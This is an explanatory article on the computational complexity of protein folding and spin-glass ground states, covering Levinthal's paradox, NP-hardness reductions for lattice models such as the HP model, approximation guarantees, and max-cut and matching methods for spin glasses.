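# Computational complexity of protein folding, spin glasses and other natural processes

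## Energy minima, NP-hardness and the apparent conflict between them

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. It applies to physics and chemistry because many questions in those fields amount to finding which of an enormous number of possible arrangements has the lowest energy. For simplified models of proteins, and for the disordered magnets called spin glasses, researchers have proved that finding this arrangement is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method works on every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Yet real proteins fold in seconds or less. Explaining how both can be true involves the physics of proteins and magnets as well as the theory of computation, and the answer affects how far anyone can hope to predict the behaviour of molecules by calculation.

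### Proteins and their native states

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of about twenty kinds. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*, they can join in any order, and a chain may contain from several to thousands of them. The chain can rotate around many of its bonds, so it has a vast number of possible shapes, or conformations. A typical protein functions in the cell in just one of these, its native state. Heat, acid or a chemical such as urea can unfold the chain, which stops the protein from working.

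Christian Anfinsen and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health asked what leads an unfolded chain back to its native state. *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1972) describes their test on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids. Eight sulphur-bearing groups along its chain pair off to form four cross-links, and only one of the 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 possible pairings is native. The researchers broke the links and let them re-form in concentrated urea, which kept the chain from folding properly. This produced a scrambled mixture with about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity. They then removed the urea and added a little of a reagent that lets the groups swap partners. The mixture turned, often over hours, into a uniform product that they could not distinguish from the native enzyme.

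Experiments of this sort led Anfinsen to what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis: in a protein's normal surroundings, the native state is the one in which the free energy of the whole system, including the water around the chain, is lowest, so the amino acid sequence determines the shape. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a system in equilibrium favours states where it is low. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues average over the water in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, which leaves a single number for each conformation. The simplified models used in hardness proofs also assign one number to each conformation, usually called its energy. The conformation with the smallest number is the ground state, or global minimum.

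The ribonuclease experiment is better evidence that the sequence and the solution determine the folded state than that this state has the lowest possible energy. Chains that started with many different wrong links all reached the same state, with only the sequence and the solution to direct them. But no such experiment can rule out a lower-energy state among shapes that none of the molecules ever took.

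### Levinthal's count

Cyrus Levinthal had raised that doubt a few years before, because a protein chain can take so many shapes. The usual version of the count is in Macmillan's *The Amino Acid Sequence of a Protein Determines Its Three-Dimensional Structure*, a chapter of a biochemistry textbook. If each residue (an amino acid that has joined a chain) can take three shapes, a chain of 100 residues has $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, conformations. Trying $10^{13}$ of them every second would take $5\times10^{34}$ seconds, or about $1.6\times10^{27}$ years, whereas the universe is about $10^{10}$ years old. By Anfinsen's figures, staphylococcal nuclease, a real protein of 149 residues, refolds in two phases with half-times of about 50 and 200 milliseconds.

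The paradox hardly depends on the exact numbers. Bryngelson and colleagues allow only two shapes per residue and a picosecond for each trial, and still get more than $10^{10}$ years. Levinthal's own estimate was far larger. In the notes of a talk, Levinthal (1969), *How to Fold Graciously*, a protein of 150 residues has $10^{300}$ possible configurations and time to try at most about $10^8$ of them. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, point out that the paper people most often cite for the paradox contains nothing about it.

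Levinthal explained folding by proposing that contacts between nearby parts of the chain form early and guide the rest. He inferred that the final state need not have the lowest free energy, as long as it sits in an energy well deep enough to survive disturbances in a cell. As evidence, he cited a mutant enzyme that regained its activity only below 37°C but, once formed, was stable up to 90°C, which would be odd if the final state depended on equilibrium alone. However, the slow step in that case turned out to be the joining of two chains, so the example bears more on how proteins assemble than on how a single chain folds.

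The number of possible conformations shows that a protein does not fold by trying them all, but it does not show that folding is impossible. The argument for impossibility treats every conformation as equally likely to come next, whereas physical forces favour some moves over others. If the energy landscape slopes towards the native state like a funnel, the protein can reach that state without an exhaustive search.

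### Spins and frustration

Magnets give a cleaner example of the same kind of minimisation. In the simplest model each atom carries a spin, a tiny magnet that points either up ($s_i=+1$) or down ($s_i=-1$). A number $J_{ij}$, the coupling, describes how spins $i$ and $j$ affect each other, and the total energy is

$$H=-\sum J_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

with each coupled pair counted once. A positive coupling is an aligning bond: it lowers the energy when the two spins agree. A negative coupling is an opposing bond and lowers the energy when they differ. A bond is satisfied when its two spins have the arrangement that lowers the energy.

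A hundred spins have $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, but if every bond is aligning, no search is needed, because all spins up (or all down) satisfies every bond. The difficulty arises when aligning and opposing bonds occur together. Suppose four spins sit at the corners of a square, with bonds of equal strength $J$ along the sides, three aligning and one opposing. If one spin is up, satisfying the aligning bonds makes the other three point up too. The opposing bond is then unsatisfied, because the spins at its ends are equal.

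None of the 16 states satisfies all four bonds. Each spin belongs to two bonds, so its sign cancels when the four quantities $J_{ij}s_is_j$ around the square are multiplied together. The product therefore has the same sign as the product of the four couplings, which is negative. Satisfied bonds contribute positive factors and unsatisfied bonds contribute negative ones, so the number of unsatisfied bonds must be odd. Eight of the states leave one bond unsatisfied and have energy $-2J$, while the other eight leave three unsatisfied and have energy $+2J$. If all four bonds favoured alignment, the lowest energy would be $-4J$, and only two states would have it.

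Physicists call this inability to satisfy all of a system's interactions at once "frustration". A loop of such bonds is frustrated if it has an odd number of opposing bonds. *Frustrated spin systems* (Erzan, 1984) gives this rule along with the definition of frustration that Gérard Toulouse proposed in 1977.

The little square is still easy. Flipping a spin at one end of its unsatisfied bond satisfies that bond and breaks the next one along, leaving the energy unchanged, so repeated flips can lead through all eight ground states in a ring. A spin glass is a magnet in which a random mixture of aligning and opposing interactions couples many spins. Its loops overlap, so a choice that lowers the energy of one loop may raise the energy of several others. The energy of every state can be pictured as height over a map on which similar states lie close together. On this energy landscape, a frustrated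 system has many valleys. The bottom of each is a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower, though a state with much lower energy may exist far away.

Chains have frustration too. Bryngelson and colleagues give the example of two water-repelling residues far apart along a random sequence. Bringing them together lowers the energy, but it also brings their neighbours together, and these are often a poor match.

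### What NP-hard means

It takes a theory to tell hard problems from easy ones, because a problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy. Suppose that 100 towns on a flat map need a cable network, and that cables may meet only in towns. There are $100^{98}$, or $10^{196}$, ways to connect them without a redundant cable, far more than the $5\times10^{47}$ conformations in the textbook count for a chain of 100 residues. Yet a computer can find the shortest network in a moment. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, November 2026) reports a new algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. If the cables may also meet at junctions in open country, the shortest network is called a Steiner tree, and finding it is NP-hard, as Aaronson's earlier survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* recounts.

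In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, such as "given these couplings, what is the ground state?", and an instance is one member of the family, with specific couplings. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size $n$, for example $n^3$. Exponential time means growth like $2^n$, where each extra spin doubles the number of steps. At a billion steps a second and $n=100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps finishes in a millisecond, and one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $4\times10^{13}$ years.

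P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the Sudoku puzzle as an illustration: filling it in can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. "Does this magnet have a state with energy at most $E$?" belongs to NP, because anyone who receives such a state can add up its bonds. (A claim that the state is the very lowest is another matter. Adding up its bonds gives no assurance that nothing lies below it.)

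Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another whose answer gives the answer to the original. The second problem is therefore at least as hard as the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are known. They include the travelling salesman problem (deciding whether there is a tour no longer than a given length) and 3-SAT (deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logic formula of a certain simple form). A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

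To prove that protein folding is NP-hard, a mathematician takes an arbitrary instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard and builds from it a chain whose lowest-energy fold encodes the answer. The proof does not show that any organism makes proteins like these chains.

"NP-hard" should not be read as "needs exponential time". Older accounts, including that of Bryngelson and colleagues, say that NP-complete problems require exponential time, but nobody had proved this, and it is false for 3-SAT. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, apart from a polynomial factor, which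 is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ barely changes between a hundred variables and a million, so on this formula the saving matters more in theory than in practice.

Whether P equals NP remains open. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. Aaronson put his confidence at 96% on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. The next day he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", as quoted by Basu and Sabin. Fortnow disagrees, writing in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) that he does not expect to live to see one, whether from people or machines.

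Proving either P = NP or P ≠ NP might change less in practice than expected. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could work well on the instances people care about. The second is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but these may be rare or strange. Average-case difficulty concerns instances drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as spin glasses whose couplings are set by independent coin tosses. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average, and whether it is easy on average can depend on the distribution.

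### Three claims that seem to clash

The puzzle can now be put exactly. Each of these claims looks reasonable by itself:

1. Finding the state of lowest energy is NP-hard.
2. Physical systems reach that state fast.
3. A computer can simulate physical systems efficiently, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system and the duration of the process.

If proteins and spin glasses quickly settle into their energy minima, and finding those minima is NP-hard, then every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The algorithm translates an instance of the problem into a chain of amino acids or a set of couplings, simulates the system until it settles, and reads the answer off the final state. Every step would take polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor published this argument about soap films and accepted the conclusion.

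Anyone who thinks that P ≠ NP has to reject one of the claims or show that they concern different things. Physical systems may often fail to reach their energy minimum. A protein or a cooling magnet might stop in a state that is merely kinetically accessible, meaning one that it reaches from its starting point in the time available. Levinthal suggested this for proteins.

Or perhaps proteins do reach the energy minimum, but only because evolution has kept sequences for which it is easy to reach. Finding the minimum would then be hard over the set of all possible sequences, even though the small subset found in nature folds quickly. Aaronson infers that an artificial protein built to encode a hard 3-SAT instance might not fold as quickly or as reliably as natural ones.

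The apparent conflict might also come from the models, since a proof about beads on a grid applies to real molecules only if the grid keeps whatever makes the real problem hard or easy. The two fields also use "fast" differently. Laboratory folding times are measured on particular molecules of limited size, while complexity theory describes how running time grows as the size of the problem increases without limit.

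The remaining option is to reject the claim about simulation. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and nobody knows how to simulate every quantum system efficiently on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could do it, but then the three claims would imply that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which no one has found a way to do. A quantum computer that searches $2^n$ candidates without exploiting any structure still needs about $2^{n/2}$ steps, as Aaronson's survey explains. To resolve the conflict this way, a protein would have to exploit some physical process that even quantum computers can't simulate efficiently.

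The hardness proofs cannot establish which of these answers is correct. Bryngelson and colleagues make this point about the two answers that biologists take most seriously, that proteins miss the global minimum or that evolution has selected the sequences able to find it. Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, drew on both. After proving the problem NP-hard for a lattice model, they argued that natural folding is not a search for the global minimum, but suggested why many proteins may reach it anyway.

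## Proofs that folding a chain on a lattice is NP-hard

A lattice model represents a protein as a string of beads on a regular grid. Each bead stands for one amino acid, neighbours along the chain occupy neighbouring grid points, and no two beads share a point. Mathematicians call a path that obeys these rules a self-avoiding walk. The model leaves out most of the chemistry, but it defines the problem of finding the lowest-energy conformation precisely enough for a proof. Most hardness results about protein folding concern models of this kind.

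### The HP model

The biophysicist Ken Dill proposed the best-known lattice model in 1985. It sorts the twenty amino acids into two types, hydrophobic (H), which avoid water, and polar (P), which do not. Two H beads form a contact if they are next to each other on the lattice but not along the chain. The energy drops by one for each contact and depends on nothing else, so the ground state is the shape with the most contacts. The model is based on the idea that proteins fold mainly by burying their hydrophobic parts in a compact core.

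Much of the work on this problem uses a flat square lattice. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, by Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, cites an argument for this choice by Dill and Hue Sun Chan: for chains of up to about 30 beads, two dimensions give a more realistic ratio of surface to interior than three.

The chain HPPH can take 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 shapes on a square lattice. The first step can go in any of four directions and each later step in three, because the chain cannot double back, and three steps are too few to close a loop. In 8 of the shapes, the chain turns twice in the same direction, tracing three sides of a square, so the two H beads end up side by side. These 8 shapes have energy −1 and the other 28 have energy 0. The 8 are rotations and mirror images of one another, so HPPH has only one ground state up to symmetry.

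With three more beads, the chain HPPHPPH has 780 shapes. The middle H touches both of the others in 16 of these, for an energy of −2, and only one of them in another 224. *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* (Bahi, Bienia and colleagues, 2013) counts 120,292 shapes for a chain of 12 beads. But as with the cable networks, a large number of candidates does not make a problem hard, so proving that folding is hard requires a reduction.

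### Unger and Moult's reduction

Unger and Moult (1993) began with the optimal linear arrangement problem. In this problem, $n$ components have to go into $n$ slots along a line, and each pair needs a certain number of wires between them. The question is whether some order keeps the total length of wire to at most $B$. For example, suppose there are three components, where A and C need five wires and each of the other pairs needs one. The order A, B, C uses 1 + 1 + (5 × 2) = 12 units of wire, while B, A, C uses 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. The problem is NP-complete for general $n$.

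The model protein sits on a cubic lattice where cells count as neighbours if they share even a corner, so each cell has 26 neighbours. Each pair of beads adds $c \cdot g$ to the energy, where $c$ is a coefficient that depends on the types of the two beads and $g$ is a function of their separation along each of the three axes. The folding problem is to decide whether some shape has energy at most $B$.

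To translate an arrangement problem into a folding problem, Unger and Moult make each component a bead of its own type and set the penalty for each pair of beads to the number of wires between the two components. Beads that are neighbours along the chain must stay together, a constraint that loose components don't have, so they put $3n+2$ neutral beads between each component and the next, where $n$ is the number of components. These beads have zero penalty with every other bead and only add slack to the chain.

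The function $g$ then forces the components into a row:

$$g=\begin{cases}|\Delta x| & \text{if } \Delta y=\Delta z=0,\\[2pt] (B+1)/C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the smallest non-zero cost. Two components on the same line along the $x$-axis contribute their number of wires times their distance apart, exactly as in the arrangement problem. If two components that need wires are not on the same such line, that pair alone contributes at least $C\times(B+1)/C=B+1$, which is over the budget. Components may leave gaps along the line, but closing the gaps only lowers the energy.

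The slack string can always join the components, whatever their order. The connecting pieces run alternately above and below the line, and each moves sideways in its own horizontal plane, so no two collide. In the worst case, a piece has to go up about $n$ cells, across $n$ and down $n$, with two more beads to step out of the vertical plane and back, which accounts for the $3n+2$. A piece that is longer than necessary can use up the extra length by extending further out in its horizontal plane.

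A shape with energy at most $B$ therefore exists exactly when the components can be arranged within the budget. The chain has only about $3n^2$ beads, so the translation is fast, and a fast folding algorithm would also solve the arrangement problem quickly.

### Energies made to order

The proof is correct, but the hardness comes mostly from the function $g$, which is nothing like a force between molecules. Its value depends on whether two beads lie along one particular axis. It also contains $B$ and $C$, which change from one instance to the next, and a problem with $n$ components needs $n$ types of bead besides the neutral one. Real proteins have about twenty types of amino acid, and the same laws of physics apply to every protein.

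Unger and Moult defended the sudden jump in $g$ by noting that restrictions on the bond angles of real chains make some positions practically unreachable, so the real free energy is effectively discontinuous too. This is a reasonable defense of the jump, but it does not explain why the energy should depend on the budget of a wiring problem. They also thought it very unlikely that the real energy function is an easy special case, because realistic energy functions are complicated and have rugged landscapes. They acknowledged that their method did not work for simpler models, such as a square lattice with only one kind of contact, because it needs the extra dimensions and the diagonal moves.

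Two other early proofs had similar problems. In *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, Ngo and Marks (1992) treated idealised carbon chains with realistic bond angles. They started from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous, because a standard method solves it in time proportional to the length of the list times the sum of its numbers. Istrail and Lam (2009), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Protein Folding in Lattice Models*, therefore criticise the proof for using an encoding of an instance that is exponential in the size of the chain. Ngo and Marks wrote that a general energy-minimising algorithm could still be efficient for proteins if it exploited some property of proteins that rules out the geometric constructions in their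 proof.

Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of Protein Folding*, used a more physically realistic energy function. Points on a lattice carry charges of −1, 0 or +1, and each pair within a cut-off distance contributes the product of its charges divided by the distance between them. He encoded three-dimensional matching. Given three sets of $q$ members each and a list of $k$ permitted triples, each with one member from every set, the problem is to decide whether $q$ of the triples cover every member exactly once. Fraenkel built a "bed" with $3q$ charged slots, one for each member, and a rigid rod for each triple, with charges placed to fit that triple's three slots. A rod that fits into the bed contributes −40 to the energy, and one placed elsewhere contributes −16. The total can reach $-40q-16(k-q)$ only if $q$ rods fit into the bed together without sharing a slot, which means their triples form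 a matching.

Fraenkel's law of attraction stays much the same from one instance to the next, which brings it closer to a plausible energy than Unger and Moult's. But his "protein" is a collection of rigid frames whose parts can lie on top of one another, rather than a chain like theirs.

### From unlimited types of bead to two

Later proofs fixed the rules in advance, so that only the sequence could vary. Istrail and Lam trace the progress. In 1996 Mike Paterson and Teresa Przytycka proved hardness for chains on square and cubic lattices where only contacts between identical beads count, though the number of bead types still grew with the chain. Ashwin Nayak, Alistair Sinclair and Uri Zwick then proved hardness with a fixed number of types, $10^{300}$. In 1999 John Atkins and William Hart reduced the number to 12 on the cubic lattice, which is fewer than real proteins use.

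Hart and Sorin Istrail showed in 1997 that some folding models stay NP-complete on any of the Bravais lattices, the repeating grids of crystallography. The result also holds when the energy depends on distances between beads, and when side chains stick out from the backbone. This addressed a different concern, that hardness might depend on the particular grid or energy function. Small changes to a problem often overturn such results, and Istrail and Lam remark that adding 1 to the quantity being optimised can turn an easy problem into a hard one or the reverse.

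In 1998 two groups proved that folding is NP-hard in the HP model itself. This mattered because Dill had designed the model in 1985 to study proteins, not to prove hardness results.

Crescenzi and colleagues proved that folding is NP-hard on the square lattice. They started from the problem of finding a Hamilton path, a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. They counted losses instead of contacts. A loss is a side of an H bead that faces a P bead or an empty point, not counting the sides that join the H to its neighbours along the chain. An H in the middle of a chain has two free sides, and each loss takes half a contact off the maximum, so the shape with the fewest losses has the most contacts.

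Each of the network's $n$ nodes gets a codeword of $8n$ letters. A trick due to Luca Trevisan makes the codewords of two nodes differ in $7n/2$ places if the nodes are linked and in $4n$ places if they are not. Each node becomes a large batch of identical strings. Each string has a middle part, mostly of H beads, that spells out the codeword twice, between two far longer tails of P beads. The best fold lays all the strings out straight, side by side, so that their H parts form a large square. Strings from the same batch match perfectly, so losses occur only where one batch meets the next. Each place where their codewords differ causes one loss in each of the two copies. If the order of the batches follows a Hamilton path, the total is $2\times(n-1)\times 7n/2=7n(n-1)$. Each pair of neighbouring batches whose nodes are not linked adds another $n$ losses.

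Most of the proof shows that no other kind of fold does as well. With so few losses, the H beads must form a nearly square region, with almost the smallest possible perimeter for its area, and the strings must run nearly straight across it.

A protein is a single chain, so the strings must be joined, and the order in which they are joined might prevent them from lying in the order that solves the problem. To avoid this, Crescenzi and colleagues used networks that can be drawn flat without links crossing, and added a standard route that visits every node. Long runs of P beads link the batches along this route. Any solution of the original problem crosses the standard route in a way that lets the linking runs lie in the plane without crossing each other.

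This translation takes polynomial time, as NP-hardness requires, but the polynomial is very large. Before the strings are joined, there are $L=180n^{14}$ of them, each with more than $2L^4$ beads. For a network of ten nodes, that comes to about $4\times10^{81}$ beads, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet a computer could try every route through ten nodes almost instantly. The proof is still valid, and one that needs fewer beads may exist, but this one doesn't show how hard it is to fold chains a few hundred beads long.

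Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for the cubic lattice. As Istrail and Lam describe it, the proof relies on the fact that $m^3$ H beads have the most neighbouring pairs when they fill a solid $m\times m\times m$ cube. The problem is then to decide whether a given chain can fold so that its H beads fill the cube exactly. An H next to a P along the chain must be on the cube's surface, since the P has to be outside. An H with a P on both sides must be on an edge or at a corner, because only those points have two neighbours outside the cube. A suitable sequence can therefore force parts of the chain to share limited space.

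That makes it possible to encode bin packing, the problem of deciding whether items of given sizes fit into a given number of equal bins. Unlike partition, bin packing stays hard even when the sizes are small numbers, so stretches of chain can represent the sizes without becoming exponentially long.

These two proofs answer the objection about tailor-made energies, at least for the HP model on these two lattices. Hardness on one lattice does not imply hardness on another. In 2009 Istrail and Lam still listed the flat hexagonal lattice, where each point has three neighbours, as an open case, and said it would be intriguing if a polynomial-time algorithm existed for it. NP-hardness does not rule out exact algorithms that take less than exponential time, and one is known for the HP model.

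### Folds with a guaranteed number of contacts

If finding the best fold is hard, one can still look for a fold that is provably close to the best. An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always achieves at least a stated fraction of the maximum. Hart and Istrail (1995) gave the first one for the HP model in *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-Eighths of Optimal*.

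Their method depends on a parity rule. If the points of a square lattice are coloured black and white like a chessboard, every step along the chain changes colour, so beads in odd positions occupy one colour and beads in even positions the other. A contact joins neighbouring points, so it always pairs an odd H with an even H. Let $O$ and $E$ be the numbers of H beads in odd and even positions. An H inside the chain has two free sides, so no fold can have more than $2\min(O,E)$ contacts, apart from one or two extra at the ends of the chain.

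(The ends can matter in a surprising way. Kjos-Hanssen (2025), in *Concatenative nonmonotonicity and optimal links in HP protein folding models*, gives a chain of 26 beads with six H beads, one at each end, that can make seven contacts. Adding a P to each end takes away a free side from each end bead, and the longer chain can make at most six.)

The algorithm finds a point in the chain with at least half of the even H beads on one side and at least half of the odd H beads on the other. Such a point always exists, because cutting the chain so that each part has half the even H beads leaves at least half the odd ones in one of the parts. The algorithm then bends the chain at that point into a hairpin and pushes the unwanted beads out into loops, so that the even H beads of one arm face the odd H beads of the other. This makes at least $\tfrac12\min(O,E)$ contacts, a quarter of the upper limit.

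On the cubic lattice, an H inside the chain has four free sides, so the limit is about $4\min(O,E)$. The algorithm stacks many short hairpins in layers, which gives nearly half the H beads of one parity three contacts each, one within the layer and one with each of the layers above and below. That guarantees three eighths of the limit, minus a small correction that matters less as chains get longer. Both algorithms run in time proportional to the chain's length.

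Later work improved some of these guarantees, but only slightly on the original lattices. The figures come from Istrail and Lam's survey.

| Lattice | First guarantee | Best guarantee by 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1/4 (1995) | 1/3 (2002) |
| Cubic | 3/8 (1995) | 0.37501 (2004) |
| Flat triangular | 1/2 (1996) | 6/11 (1997) |
| Face-centred cubic, with side chains | 31/36 (1997) | 31/36 (1997) |

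The points of the face-centred cubic lattice are arranged like stacked oranges, each with 12 neighbours, and amino acids in real proteins pack in a similar way. On the square lattice, guarantees are hard to improve partly because the upper limit of $2\min(O,E)$ contacts is too high for some sequences. Alantha Newman found sequences whose best fold has only about half that many contacts, so comparing an algorithm's folds with this limit can't prove a guarantee of more than one half. For chains with certain protein-like patterns, Volker Heun raised the 86% guarantee to 88.1%.

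These algorithms may be of little use to someone who wants to know a protein's structure, because they guarantee a number of contacts rather than a particular shape. For the sequence HPPHPPH, all 240 shapes with at least one contact meet a guarantee of half the maximum, but only 16 of them are ground states, and those 16 are copies of two different folds. The hairpin algorithm also gives every sequence much the same architecture, but architecture distinguishes one real protein from another.

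The gap between contacts and shape also explains how it can be hard to find the optimum but easy to get near it. In the ten-node example above, the best fold makes about $3\times10^{32}$ contacts if a Hamilton path exists and at least five fewer if none does. An algorithm could find 99.9999% of the contacts without determining whether a Hamilton path exists. Crescenzi and colleagues accordingly say that little about approximation follows from their reduction. Nayak, Sinclair and Zwick proved that even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, but for their model with $10^{300}$ types of bead.

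### Whether more realistic models must be harder

Unger and Moult wrote that if their simple model was hard, more realistic ones would be even harder. They therefore rejected the idea that every amino-acid sequence, natural or random, folds to its global energy minimum. Their claim about realistic models is easy to accept, since simulating every atom takes more work than moving beads on a grid.

Istrail and Lam call this the "More-is-Harder" fallacy. The inference holds for exhaustive search, where more detail means more to search through. It also holds when one problem contains another. If folding is hard for some set of sequences, it is hard for any larger set that includes them, under the same energy rules. But a realistic protein model does not contain the HP model in this way. Its energy function and constraints are different, and a chain that encodes a Hamilton path in one model may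 encode nothing in the other. In the previous section's cable network problem, adding the constraint that cables meet only in towns turns an NP-hard problem into an easy one.

Istrail and Lam give the table of guarantees as an example. Side chains make the model more like a protein, yet the best guarantee with side chains is 86%, compared with about 38% for plain chains on the cubic lattice. This is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because the two guarantees are for different lattices, and a better approximation does not show that the exact minimum is easier to find.

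Constraints can also make a problem harder. In *Computational Complexity of Flattening Fixed-Angle Orthogonal Chains*, Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2022) studied whether a chain of equal links, with every joint fixed either straight or at a right angle, can lie flat without crossing itself. An open chain always can, by alternating left and right turns. The problem becomes NP-complete if the chain has to close into a loop or fit in a box of a given size. A more realistic model could therefore be easier or harder, and a proof about a lattice does not determine which.

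The same mistake can lead to the opposite conclusion about nature. Fraenkel considered whether nature solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and suggested encoding such problems in proteins and reading off the answers. Istrail and Lam criticise a version of this idea in which someone proves that a folding model is NP-hard, observes that proteins fold quickly, and concludes that nature solves NP-hard problems quickly. The model is simpler than nature because it leaves out atomic detail, and more general because it allows strings of H and P that no organism has ever made.

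Another objection, from Bahi and colleagues in 2013, is that the hardness proof of Crescenzi and colleagues allows any final shape that does not overlap itself, whether or not a chain could fold into it. Bahi and colleagues considered chains on the square lattice that start out straight and fold by pivots, where everything beyond a chosen bead swings round by 90 degrees. Such a chain can reach every self-avoiding shape if it may overlap itself on the way, but some shapes are out of reach if every intermediate shape must also avoid overlaps. Chains of up to 11 steps can still reach all their shapes, but a computer search found four completely locked shapes with between 158 and 914 steps. Forbidding collisions during the swing as well excludes more shapes.

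From this they concluded that the NP-completeness of protein folding "does not hold", because the proof covers shapes that do not occur in nature. That conclusion goes too far, since the theorem about all self-avoiding shapes still stands, and they concede that the restricted problem is probably NP-complete too if most shapes remain accessible. Removing some candidates does not by itself make a search easier. The same reduction would prove the restricted problem NP-hard if the chain could reach the intended fold whenever a Hamilton path exists, because when there is no such path, no fold, accessible or not, has few enough losses.

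Their rules for movement are also artificial. A real chain moves in three dimensions and bends in many places at once, so a shape that is locked on a flat grid may not be locked in water. Still, Bahi and colleagues are right that the hardness proofs concern the lowest-energy shape among all geometrically possible shapes, but a folding protein can end up only in one that is kinetically accessible.

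## Proofs that finding a spin glass's ground state is NP-hard

The early protein proofs required a new energy function for each instance. Spin glasses don't have this problem because their energy is always $H=-\sum J_{ij}s_is_j$. An instance is just a list of couplings, which do vary from place to place in a real spin glass. The difficulty depends mainly on which spins can interact. On some lattices, a fast algorithm finds the ground state whatever the couplings are, while on others the problem is NP-hard.

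### The ground state as a maximum cut

In the maximum-cut problem, every link of a network has a weight. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Any state of a magnet splits its spins in this way, into those pointing up and those pointing down. A bond between the groups adds $J_{ij}$ to the energy and a bond within a group subtracts $J_{ij}$, so

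$$H=-\sum_{\text{all bonds}}J_{ij}\;+\;2\sum_{\text{bonds between groups}}J_{ij}.$$

The first sum is the same for every state, so minimising the energy means minimising the second sum. This is the maximum-cut problem with weights $-J_{ij}$.

For example, suppose spins A, B and C form a triangle of opposing bonds, with strength 3 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 1 between C and A. An aligning bond of strength 2 joins C to a fourth spin, D. The weights are then 3, 2, 1 and −2. The best of the eight ways to split the spins puts B on its own, for a total weight of 3 + 2 = 5. The first sum contributes 4 to the energy and the cut contributes −10, so the ground state has energy −6. Only the bond between C and A, the weakest in the triangle, is unsatisfied.

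Conversely, any maximum-cut problem with positive weights can be translated into a magnet in which every bond is opposing. Since maximum cut is NP-hard, so is finding the ground state when any spin may interact with any other. *Frustrated Systems* describes the search for a ground state as a minimum-cut problem, with the couplings as weights. Fast algorithms find minimum cuts when no weight is negative, so the ground state is easy to find when all bonds are aligning, even in a magnetic field that pushes some spins up and others down. Those algorithms fail when a magnet has both aligning and opposing bonds.

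### Pairing off frustrated squares

Atoms interact mostly with their neighbours, so lattices are more relevant to physics than arbitrary networks. The simplest case is a flat square lattice with free edges, where every bond has strength $J$ and there is no magnetic field. In every state, each frustrated square has an odd number of unsatisfied bonds and each unfrustrated square has an even number.

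If we draw a short line across each unsatisfied bond in any state, joining the centres of the squares on either side, an odd number of lines meet in each frustrated square and an even number in every other square. The lines therefore form strings that connect the frustrated squares in pairs. A string can also run off the edge of the lattice, so the outside counts as one more square. Each unsatisfied bond has $2J$ more energy than a satisfied one, so the ground state is the one with the shortest total length of string.

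Suppose four frustrated squares, far from the edges, have centres that form a rectangle three steps wide and two steps high. Pairing them along the width takes 3 + 3 = 6 unsatisfied bonds, pairing them diagonally takes 5 + 5 = 10, and pairing them along the height takes 2 + 2 = 4. We can recover the spins by fixing one and working outwards, satisfying each bond unless a string crosses it.

Twenty frustrated squares can be paired in 654,729,075 ways, but there is no need to try them all. Finding the best pairing is a minimum-weight perfect matching problem, which Jack Edmonds's "blossom" algorithm solves in polynomial time. Bieche and colleagues applied matching to spin glasses in 1980. The method also works for bonds of unequal strength, which only change the weight of each step. *Exact Ground States of Large Two-Dimensional Planar Ising Spin Glasses* (2008) used a related method to find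 ground states of lattices of up to 3000 × 3000 spins.

The method relies on each bond lying between two squares, but a bond inside a cubic lattice belongs to four. The unsatisfied bonds then mark out surfaces instead of strings. The task becomes finding the surfaces of least area whose edges run through the frustrated squares, a problem that matching doesn't solve.

### A second layer or a magnetic field

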